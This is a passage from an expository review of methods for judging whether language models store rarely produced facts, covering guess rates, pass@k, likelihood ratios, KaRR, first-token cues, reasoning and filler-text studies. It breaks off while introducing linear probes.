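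The guess rate therefore varies widely between questions. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues' set of 4,326 questions, 32.8% of the answers are dates and 15.3% are numbers. Some of these are hard to guess, such as the exact day on which an album was certified gold, but others have only a few dozen plausible values. The guess rate for a long passage reproduced word for word is negligible.

Pass@k can be meaningless when there are few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this with probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values across the test set. A small Qwen model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts at each problem. Guessing among those 30 values with equal probability would succeed within 128 attempts 99% of the time.

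Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a proportion τ of attempts. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

At *k* = 128, 95% of the weight falls on required success rates (τ) below 2.3%, so pass@128 mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds and hardly measures how reliably it does. On a harder version of the probability problems, the Qwen model did well when the required success rate was under 1%, but its coverage dropped sharply at 2.5%.

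Dragoi and colleagues devised the measure for a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities. A high threshold is sensible there, but it is less useful for deciding whether a rare answer comes from memory. A threshold of 20% would exclude lucky guesses about the trio's label, but also correct answers that came from a training sentence and appear in only 0.8% of samples.

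### The same answer for other subjects

A better approach is to measure how often the model gives the same answer to questions for which that answer is wrong. This would distinguish model A, which gives Larkfield a probability of 0.8% because of a training sentence about the trio, from model B, which gives Larkfield 0.8% for every obscure folk act.

Statisticians express the comparison as a likelihood ratio:

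likelihood ratio = P(the observed hits, if the model has information about the subject) ÷ P(the observed hits, if it is only guessing)

Suppose a model with information about the trio would name the label at a rate of 1/128. It would then have a 36.9% chance of getting exactly one hit in 128 samples. The likelihood ratio compares this with the chance that a model without that information would get exactly one hit, which depends on the guess rate. If the ratio is 1, the hit is no evidence either way.

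| Guess rate | Chance of exactly one hit by guessing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128 | 36.9% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.3% | 3.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% | 29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13% | 289 |

These ratios give the strongest possible support to the view that the model has the information, because 1/128 is the rate that best fits one hit in 128. The probability that the model has a trace of the fact also depends on how common such traces are. Suppose that only one in 100 of the facts a model usually gets wrong has left a trace of this strength. A single hit then raises the probability of a trace from 1% to about 74% if the guess rate is 1 in 100,000, but only to about 3% if the guess rate is 1 in 1,000.

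Showing by sampling that the guess rate is below 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 samples without a single "Larkfield". If the model's weights are public, one can instead compute the probability of "Larkfield" for a few hundred other acts. Another check, which needs no extra samples, is to mark each run a second time against the right answer to a different question of the same kind. The share of questions that still get a hit estimates how often guessing succeeds.

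The acts compared with the trio should match it in genre, country, period and obscurity. If Larkfield released only British folk, the model may favour it for any British folk act and never mention it for a jazz band. Comparing the trio with jazz bands would then produce a huge ratio even if the model had learned nothing about this trio in particular. A model can also guess the answer from a name. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, mention the actor Jean Marais, whose native language a model can get right because his name sounds French.

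### Two attempts to correct for guessing

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how much guessing can inflate a score on LAMA, the set of fill-in-the-gap facts that Petroni and colleagues used to test BERT. Always giving the most common answer scores 22% on LAMA. Cao and colleagues built a second set, WIKI-UNI, from the same 41 relations, but gave every answer to a relation the same number of questions, so the most common answer covered only 1.7% of the questions.

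BERT's answers barely changed between LAMA and WIKI-UNI. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 58% of its output on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, although the five most frequent correct answers covered under 8% of the questions on WIKI-UNI. Precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so that the model had to complete sentences like "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, its predictions for the second blank correlated above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. They described the process as "guided guessing", in which the wording of the sentence largely determines the answer and the subject has a small influence. They also found that a sentence can score better simply because it fits the distribution of answers. When the model had to predict where people worked, "x used to work in y" produced the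 right answer 11% of the time, while "x was born in y" produced it 40% of the time.

Still, 16.5% is about ten times what a model would score on WIKI-UNI by always giving the most frequent answer. Some of that score may come from clues in names, but the result doesn't show that BERT had no information about the subjects. BERT also dates from 2018, and newer models may depend less on the wording. But any model can be tested by hiding or replacing the subject and seeing whether the answer changes.

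Dong and colleagues turned the comparison into a score for individual facts, which they call KaRR. It combines two ratios. Write *s* for the subject, *r* for the relation and *o* for the right answer:

subject ratio = P(*o* | *s*, *r*) ÷ P(*o* | *r*)

relation ratio = P(*o* | *s*, *r*) ÷ P(*o* | *s*)

KaRR = √(subject ratio × relation ratio)

The subject ratio compares the answer's probability for this subject with its average over other subjects, and the relation ratio compares the same probability with its average over other statements about the same subject. Each probability covers many wordings of the sentence and alternative names for the people and things in it. A model counts as knowing a fact if KaRR is above 22. Dong and colleagues chose this threshold so that the share of facts known to GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, matched human judgements on a sample of 200.

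Suppose the model gives "Larkfield" a probability of 0.8% in sentences about the trio's label, 0.001% in sentences about other acts' labels, and 0.01% in other sentences about the trio. The subject ratio is 800, the other ratio is 80, and KaRR is 253, so the model knows the fact despite the low probability. If the model instead gives "Larkfield" 0.8% for every act's label, the subject ratio is 1 and KaRR falls to 8.9.

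The combined score has a weakness here, though. If "Larkfield" were 500 times less likely in other sentences about the trio, a model with a subject ratio of 1 would score 22.4 and pass. That would show only that the model associates Larkfield with record labels, so the subject ratio is the part of the score to look at when a right answer is rare.

Dong and colleagues tested KaRR and some simpler rules on GPT2-XL, using false statements. They made these by replacing the right answers with answers the model favoured when it was given no subject. A good rule should count none of these statements as known.

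| Rule | True facts counted as known | False facts counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the top ten | 17.0% | 64.3% |
| Answer comes first | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| KaRR above 22 | 16.9% | 1.9% |

The top-ten rule accepted false facts almost four times as often as true ones. The test was meant to be hard, since it used false answers to which the model already gave high probability. Arbitrary wrong answers would have passed less often. But it is a fair test of the claim that a high rank shows knowledge of a particular subject, and the rule failed it. KaRR, at its chosen threshold, accepted nearly the same share of true facts as the top-ten rule and very few false ones.

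### Answers among the top 100 tokens

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on rank to argue that models store far more knowledge than they express. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the *k* most probable next tokens. In one of their examples, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer.

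On questions about the most popular tenth of entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Qwen2 1.5B answered 1.2% correctly under greedy decoding, but its Hits@100 was 75.3%. Llama 3 8B answered 9.8% correctly and had a Hits@100 of 90.5%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models often hold the right answer but fail to output it.

The marking rule makes this hard to accept. Because an answer can span several tokens, a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer. "Larkfield" contains seven such sequences, so "Park", "Mark" and "field" would all match. If a model's vocabulary splits 1987 into "198" and "7", then "198" matches every year of that decade, and ten such tokens match every year from 1900 to 1999.

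With 100 tokens to check, an accidental match can become likely even if each token has only a small chance of matching. If each token had a 2% chance of sharing three characters with the answer, independently of the others, 87% of questions would be hits. The real chance is unknown. Scoring the same tokens against the answers to other questions would give an estimate, but Tao and colleagues report no such comparison.

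Tao and colleagues' own results give another reason for doubt. For Llama 3 8B, greedy accuracy fell from 9.8% for the most popular entities in DBpedia to 5.1% for the least popular, while Hits@100 fell only from 90.5% to 87.1%. They take this to mean that the model has retained facts about obscure entities but fails to produce them. Accidental matches would give the same pattern, since they don't depend on whether the training data covered the entity. Tao and colleagues also note that the gap appears across subject areas and that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy, but a measure dominated by accidental matches could easily produce both results.

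In a more informative experiment, Tao and colleagues tested what the models would say if they couldn't answer "unsure", which the prompt had allowed. They removed the tokens leading to that answer, took the most probable one left, and let the model continue from there. On the popular DBpedia entities, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B and from 1.2% to 2.4% for Qwen2 1.5B. So some correct answers had ranked just below "unsure", although making a model guess will always produce some extra hits. Qwen2 1.5B's gain of 1.2 percentage points is also tiny compared with the 75.3% that Hits@100 suggests.

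### A judge that is wrong once in 200 times

All these calculations assume that an answer marked correct is correct. Suppose a judge model wrongly accepts 0.5% of wrong answers, each error being independent of the others. If the model being tested never gives the right answer, the chance that a run still appears to contain one is:

1 − 0.995^128 ≈ 47%

An error rate that would hardly affect an ordinary accuracy score can therefore put a false hit in nearly half of all runs. It also makes a single hit almost no evidence that the model knows the fact, even when the guess rate is low. At a guess rate of 1 in 100,000, one hit had a likelihood ratio of 289 with a perfect judge, but one accepted answer has a ratio of about 1 with this judge, because a marking error explains it about as well as a trace of the fact does.

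Checks on judges are rarely large enough to rule out such a rate. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on two, a disagreement rate low enough for comparing models. To show with 95% confidence that a judge accepts fewer than 0.5% of wrong answers, one would have to check its marking of about 600 wrong answers and find no errors. Errors may also cluster, since a judge that accepts a misspelt or partial name once will probably accept it again. The simplest remedy is for a person to read the hits, which is feasible because there are so few.

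The reference answer can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of their questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the benchmark had errors, such as ambiguous questions or contradictory sources. The error rate is probably higher among questions where a model gives one answer a hundred times and the reference answer once, because in some of those cases the model's usual answer is right.

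### Why more samples keep finding more answers

Over a large set of questions, pass@k usually keeps rising as the number of attempts grows. It is easy to read the rise as a model gradually giving up its store of facts. But the same curve appears whenever questions differ widely in their chance of success, whatever the reason. In this invented example, a quarter of the questions belong to each row:

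| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average (pass@k) | 2.8% | 19% | 43% | 68% |

Each row rises quickly and then levels off, but the average keeps rising because the model starts to answer another group of questions correctly as the previous group levels off.

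Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the mathematics behind such curves. They used the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is close to the failure rate once most attempts succeed. For a single problem, it shrinks exponentially, so every additional attempt eventually multiplies it by the same factor. For the average over many problems, earlier studies had found a much slower decline, a power law:

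−log(average pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.3, doubling the number of attempts reduces this quantity by only 19%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears if the density of success rates across problems is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. With *b* = 0.3, for every 100 problems with a success rate below 1%, about 50 have a rate below 0.1% and about 25 have a rate below 0.01%. They found roughly this kind of distribution when they examined the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems.

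The proof holds whatever the reason for the low success rates. A model with no information about any of the subjects would produce exactly the averages in the table if its chances of guessing correctly ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 across the questions. One would therefore expect a curve that is still rising at 128 attempts whether or not the model had stored the facts.

A run of *n* samples also can't distinguish between success rates much below 1/*n*, because nearly all questions with such rates show no correct answers. To deal with this, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution of success rates to the whole set, so that its share below 1/*n* matched the share of problems with no correct answers. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a similar distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts for each problem. Both methods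 can forecast how many more questions would get a correct answer in, say, 10,000 attempts, but neither can identify those questions in advance or separate remembered answers from lucky ones. Separating remembered answers from lucky ones would require marking the same samples against other questions' answers, plotting a second curve from the results, and seeing how far the original curve rises above it.

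## Studies that change the prompt, give a cue or allow reasoning

Counting answers under one prompt can't distinguish a faint memory of the trio's label from a lucky guess, but changing the prompt might. If a training sentence about the trio left a trace in the parameters, the right hint or a chance to reason could raise Larkfield from 0.8% of the answers to most of them. The same help should do much less for a model that is only guessing. But a hint can also give away part of the answer, so the results are reliable only if the experiments control for that.

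### Restoring the original passage

Calderon and colleagues ran a large test of this kind. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gives the answer after reading the text that preceded it in the original source. They wrote ten questions for each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Two include the original text, four are ordinary questions, and four are multiple-choice versions of the ordinary ones. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. For one question, the model reads Wikipedia's description of the band up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. The ordinary questions ask for the bassist (direct questions) or for the band he formed (reverse questions).

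The study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and collected about 4.5 million responses. In the table, a model counts as recalling a fact if it encodes the fact and usually answers all four ordinary questions correctly.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
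| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

(The rows leave out the 1% or less of facts that a model got right by reasoning without encoding them.)

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning. So when these models give a wrong answer about a Wikipedia fact, they have usually encoded the fact. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, lacks most of the facts.

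The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rules, because encoding requires success on either of two questions, while recall requires success on all four. If a model had a 70% chance of giving a correct response to each question, with or without the passage, it would pass the encoding test 96% of the time and the recall test only 42% of the time. But few of the strongest models' facts can fit this pattern. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 99%, which in practice requires every gradable response to be correct, these models still encoded nearly all the facts. A model with a 70% chance per response would pass that stricter encoding test only 11% of the time.

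The recall rule also requires a model to answer both direct and reverse questions correctly. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 got both direct questions right for 83%, both reverse questions right for 74%, and all four right for about 65%. Testing only direct questions would therefore give a failure rate of 17% on the encoded facts, rather than about 35%.

A question's wording mattered less than its direction. Each question had one version close to Wikipedia's phrasing and one that was more conversational, and none of 104 statistical comparisons between the versions was significant. Gains on some facts could have cancelled out losses on others, though, so these comparisons don't show whether a model can still produce each fact when the question is reworded, which Elazar and colleagues tested for BERT.

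Eight responses per question are too few to identify facts that the model produces only rarely, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of those facts are encoded. The "not recalled" column might also include facts that the model gets right in four out of eight responses.

### Could a model infer the answer from the passage?

A hundred words about a subject can greatly narrow down the possible answers. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the facts and told it to avoid answers that could be inferred from the text, such as "South Africa" after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Further checks kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers, or 36%. The encoding test also bans reasoning, which makes it harder to derive an answer from clues.

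But the instructions also asked for passages that point to only one answer, which can make the answer easier to guess without knowing the fact. One example rated "excellent" in the instructions is "tennis player", after text that introduces Liam Tarquin Broady as a British professional. A model that had never read about Broady could guess this fairly often. The later checks may have removed such cases, but they relied on a language model's judgement of what is guessable, not on a measurement.

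Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages don't reveal the answer to every model that can read them. But larger models are better at inference as well as at storing facts, so GPT-5 may still have inferred some answers. A cleaner test would use passages about events after a model's training ended, which the model could complete only by inference.

Many of the facts would be hard to infer. For example, the passage about Love and Money names three other members of the band, but nothing in it suggests "Bobby Paterson". Inference probably accounts for some of the 95–98%, but it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

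### Popular and obscure pages

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest language models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Researchers have usually attributed models' worse performance on obscure subjects to missing knowledge. Calderon's team compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones.

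Gemini 3 Pro's recall gap between popular and obscure facts (21 percentage points) is about four times as large as its encoding gap (5 points). Relative to popular facts, however, obscurity increases encoding failures more than recall failures. The model failed to encode 5.5% of the obscure facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an 11-fold difference, while its recall failure rate was only 2.4 times as high for obscure facts. Obscurity therefore still affects what a strong model stores, even though recall failures are far more common.

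Even the least-viewed of these pages are on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when they choose training data. The 94.5% encoding rate for obscure Wikipedia facts is therefore weak evidence about whether models encode facts from more obscure sources, such as a folk trio's record label that appears only in an old concert programme.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. The natural explanation is that training stored the link in one direction only.

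Calderon and colleagues tested this by comparing production with recognition (picking the right answer from a list). When the models had to produce the answer, 12 of the 13 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When they chose from four options, nine did better on the reverse questions and four did about equally well on both. In a later summary, Calderon and colleagues call the reversal curse "a recall problem", because a model that can recognise the answer must have the fact in some form.

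Multiple choice makes guessing easier, though. The options for the band that Paterson formed were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again as the other musicians' former band, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about Paterson. Picking at random in each of eight attempts would produce a majority of right answers only about 3% of the time. But a model that picks the option that seems most plausible will give the same answer every time, and it could be right for a quarter of the facts or more. If the wrong options are easier to eliminate in reverse questions, that could make the two directions look equally easy.

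A model can also recognise a reverse answer without a reverse link. Once "Love and Money" is on the list, the model can match what it learned about the band, including its bassist's name, to the question, which only takes the link from band to bassist. Recognition therefore shows that the parameters hold the fact, but not that they hold a link from "Bobby Paterson" to the band.

The same test would be easy to run on the folk trio. If the model picked Larkfield from a list that included Columbia and Decca, that would be evidence that it had stored the fact, provided it didn't also pick Larkfield for other obscure folk acts.

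### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer. They placed it at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue by greedy decoding. They borrowed the idea from research on human memory, in which people who can't recall a word often can after hearing its first sound.

It makes sense to intervene at the first token because it often decides the answer, and a name can be rare just because its first token is unlikely. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, uncertainty was highest at the first token and fell sharply afterwards. First-token uncertainty predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as average uncertainty over the whole answer.

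Sok and colleagues tested 16 open models on three sets of English trivia and search questions. They left out single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of 4,628 errors but made 5.5% of the correct answers wrong. Model size made little difference to the share of errors corrected, which was 47% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

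The effect of the cue depended on its content. A random token made every model less accurate. A plausible but wrong first token lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by 7 to 15 percentage points, and starting the reply with "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference.

Sok and colleagues also checked how highly each model had ranked the correct first token before being given it. The figures are averages over the 16 models.

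| Rank of the right first token | Errors corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 5th | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6th to 50th | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Lower than 1,000th | 30.3% | 13.6% |

(In the remaining 7.4% of errors, the wrong answer already began with the right token.)

In 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the right answer could not begin with any of the most likely first tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. Sampling with the common 95% cut-off would almost never produce the right answer in these cases, yet the cue corrected 40% of them. A model can therefore complete some right answers from a single token even though it would very rarely produce them without that token.

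### How much the token gives away

A person who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". Giving a model the first token of an answer can reveal more than a first letter does. If the model's vocabulary splits "Larkfield" into "Lark" and "field", a model that has heard of the label but knows nothing about the trio would complete "Lark" correctly, because no other label fits.

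In the English tests, the average first token was three to four characters long, depending on the model family, and between 20% and 31% were a single character. A one-character cue helped, but longer cues helped more. The cue also improved accuracy for every model in seven languages, with some of the smallest gains in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. These differences are consistent with part of the benefit coming from the information in the cue.

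Sok and colleagues tried to measure how much the cue, the first token of the correct answer, reveals by counting how many correct answers in the dataset begin with that token. They took all the questions for which the token was not among the model's likely candidates, including those the model had already answered correctly, and compared accuracy with the cue to the best accuracy obtainable from those candidates. Accuracy with the cue was higher by about 8 percentage points when only one answer began with the token, by 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did, and by about 1 point when more than 20 did. They argue that a shared token can't identify the answer by itself, so the model must have recalled the rest.

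However, the question usually removes much of that ambiguity. "Lark" might begin the names of a poet, a bird and a record company in a dataset's answers, but only the record company fits a question about which label released an album. The most widely shared tokens help only slightly, which also suggests that a cue needs to carry information to work.

### Right and wrong starts of equal probability

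A better test, which Sok and colleagues call a crossed-cue control, gives the model a right start and a wrong start that are equally plausible to it. They used a language model to sort the answers into seven types, such as people, places and organisations, then paired questions from the same dataset whose answers were of the same type. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates.

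Suppose the folk trio's label is Larkfield and another band's is Fenmoor, both invented names. The model answers each question twice, once starting with "Lark" and once with "Fen", which gives four continuations. "Lark" is right for the trio and wrong for the other band, so anything that makes "Lark" easy to continue in general affects the right and wrong answers equally. The main results include only questions where the probabilities the model had given the two starts beforehand differed by a factor of at most 2.7.

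The study measures the model's confidence as it continues. Confidence is high when the model's probability is concentrated on a few possible next tokens. If the cue gave only information about how the answer begins, the model should be equally confident after either start.

| Model | Answer changed by right start | Answer changed by wrong start | More confident after right start |
|---|---|---|---|
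| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models abandoned their original answer about equally often after either start, so a change of answer is weak evidence of what a model has stored. But they were more confident after the right start in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If the models were always more confident after the right start on some questions, and half the time on the rest, the first group would make up 20–33% of the questions.

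The preference was stronger when the right start led to a right answer. Sok and colleagues used confidence to choose between the two starts and measured how often the chosen continuation was correct. Llama 3.1 8B was correct 25.3% of the time, compared with 30.1% when it was always given the right start. Since wrong starts almost never led to right answers, confidence must have been higher for the right start in about 84% of the cases where that start led to a right answer. For the other three models, the share is between 75% and 83%.

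This is the best evidence in the study that the cue does more than help a model guess, but the control doesn't fully rule out guessing. One of two equally probable starts of the same broad type can still suit the question better. "Lark" might, for example, if the model knew only that the trio is British and that Larkfield releases British folk. Narrower answer types reduced the preference only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 69% of pairs, but even these don't capture nationality, period or genre.

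A model that recognises a right start may also still be unable to find it. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate 36 candidate answers to each question, one starting with each letter or digit. A right answer was among the candidates for 64% of the questions, but choosing the most probable candidate gave only 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for greedy decoding. When the model's own first character was wrong, it was more confident after the right character than after its own only 40% of the time.

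### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning avoids this problem because the model generates all the extra text itself. It is easy to see why reasoning would help with a question that takes several steps, but less obvious why it should help a model name a record label, since there is nothing to work out.

In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without reasoning, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for obscure facts and 11 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

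Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason became more consistent as well as more likely to succeed at least once. This can't be explained only by reasoning making answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by chance. With more variety, a model that got none of eight responses right might then get two right, but it would have no reason to get all eight right. The Gemma 3 models, which they prompted to think step by step, mostly became more likely to produce at least one right answer but less likely to be right nearly every time.

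Another possibility is that the model infers the answer from related facts. The contrast between encoded and unencoded facts doesn't rule this out, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks related facts too. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but think recall is more likely because each of their questions concerns a single fact. That argument is persuasive for a name such as Bobby Paterson. For reverse questions, reasoning may help much as multiple choice does, because the model can list some bands and check the members of each.

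Sok and colleagues found that reasoning and first-token cues tend to correct the same errors. They had Llama 3.1 8B reason before answering, with 16 attempts per question. At least one attempt succeeded for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the model encodes the fact, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues require a majority of correct responses after the original passage, without reasoning, and one success in 16 is much weaker evidence than that. An easily guessed answer would tend to pass both the cue test and the reasoning test, so some overlap would appear even if the model had stored none of these facts.

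### A hundred attempts with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on and off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. A quarter of the EntityQuestions items are about which record label represents an artist.

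With up to 100 attempts per question, pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model on both sets. The gap often widened with more attempts, and reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases for Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The benefit was no greater for questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

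But the sampling settings affect which answers can appear. The study used a top-p threshold of 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in both modes, which would remove Larkfield in the record-label example. For Qwen3 32B, it used the developer's recommended thresholds of 95% with reasoning and 80% without it. The 80% threshold would leave only Columbia and Decca in the example. So some of the answers that never appeared without reasoning may have been in the low-probability tail that the sampler discards before each draw. The higher pass@k shows that reasoning can move a right answer out of the tail, but it doesn't show that the answer's probability was negligible before.

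Reasoning also helped the later models in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. GPT-5.2 recalled a further 17.9% of the Wikipedia facts only when it could reason.

### Meaningless filler

To find out why reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated text on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

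The likely reason is that the network runs again for every token, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it has to answer. The model might instead do better just because it is in reasoning mode, so the researchers also tried the sentence only once. Repeating it gave consistently better results, so length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, and longer filler gave worse results.

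This is unusually clear evidence about what the model has stored, because "Let me think" contains no information about anyone's record label. Any information that improved the answers must have come from the question and the model's parameters. The extra computation might improve educated guesses as well as recall, and the experiment can't separate the two for an individual question. But extra computation wouldn't help a model that had no information relevant to the answer.

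Meaningless filler text accounts for most of the improvement on a single attempt, a larger share than the pass@k curves suggest. With its ordinary reasoning, the same model averaged 27.9% on 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9% on 961 of the EntityQuestions ones. The content of the reasoning matters more for pass@k over many attempts, where filler never matched real reasoning.

### Related facts as a cue

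When Gekhman and colleagues read the reasoning, they found few logical steps. The model mostly listed candidate answers, planned searches it couldn't carry out, and recalled facts related to the question. They suspected that recalling these facts helped the model answer, much as thinking about a subject can help a person remember more about it.

In one case, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the wrong name without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named a different wrong king.

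On both sets of questions, short lists of this kind recovered most of the gain in pass@k even with reasoning off, and they did considerably better than filler of the same length. For the trio, the model might recall the members' names, the album's year and the studio where they recorded it, and any of these could make "Larkfield" more likely.

The facts could also give the answer away. Gekhman and colleagues removed any statement that linked the question to either the right answer or the model's answer, but kept other mentions of those names. A statement such as "Larkfield was a small folk label" would still draw attention to Larkfield without saying who recorded for it. When they removed every mention of either answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler, so leakage is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some subtler leakage could remain, because a model that has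 already settled on Larkfield may write facts that point to it without naming it.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained two small Qwen models to write linking facts, which a model without this training then used to answer questions. This raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on questions that combine several facts. On three sets of single-fact questions, which the models had not trained on, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 8.8 points. The models also received some facts from a search, so these were not closed-book tests, but the results suggest that a model can learn to prompt itself with such facts.

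### When the related facts are invented

The cues a model generates for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues generated 100 reasoning texts for each question and used a version of Gemini with web search to check every fact in them. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

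Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts about the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them, and fitted lines to the results. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be about 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which they take as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy even when the question stays the same.

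That evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the success rates come from as few as ten texts, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. A false fact may also result from reasoning that had already gone wrong. To show that false facts cause wrong answers, researchers would have to insert them into otherwise identical texts and see whether the answers changed.

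The check helps in choosing answers in either case. Keeping only the texts that contained facts, all of them correct, raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But checking the facts requires a web search, and anyone who can search the web could look up the trio's label directly.

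## Studies that read internal states

In all the tests so far, researchers infer what a model has stored from the text it produces. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also record the intermediate numbers the network computes. If the model has stored the folk trio's label, those numbers might differ depending on whether it reads "Larkfield" or "Columbia" as the proposed answer, even though it almost never outputs "Larkfield".

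### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. Most of the probes in these studies are linear. They multiply each number *h* in the hidden state by a weight *w*, add up the results and a constant *b*, and turn the total into a probability:

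total = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

probability of "correct" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

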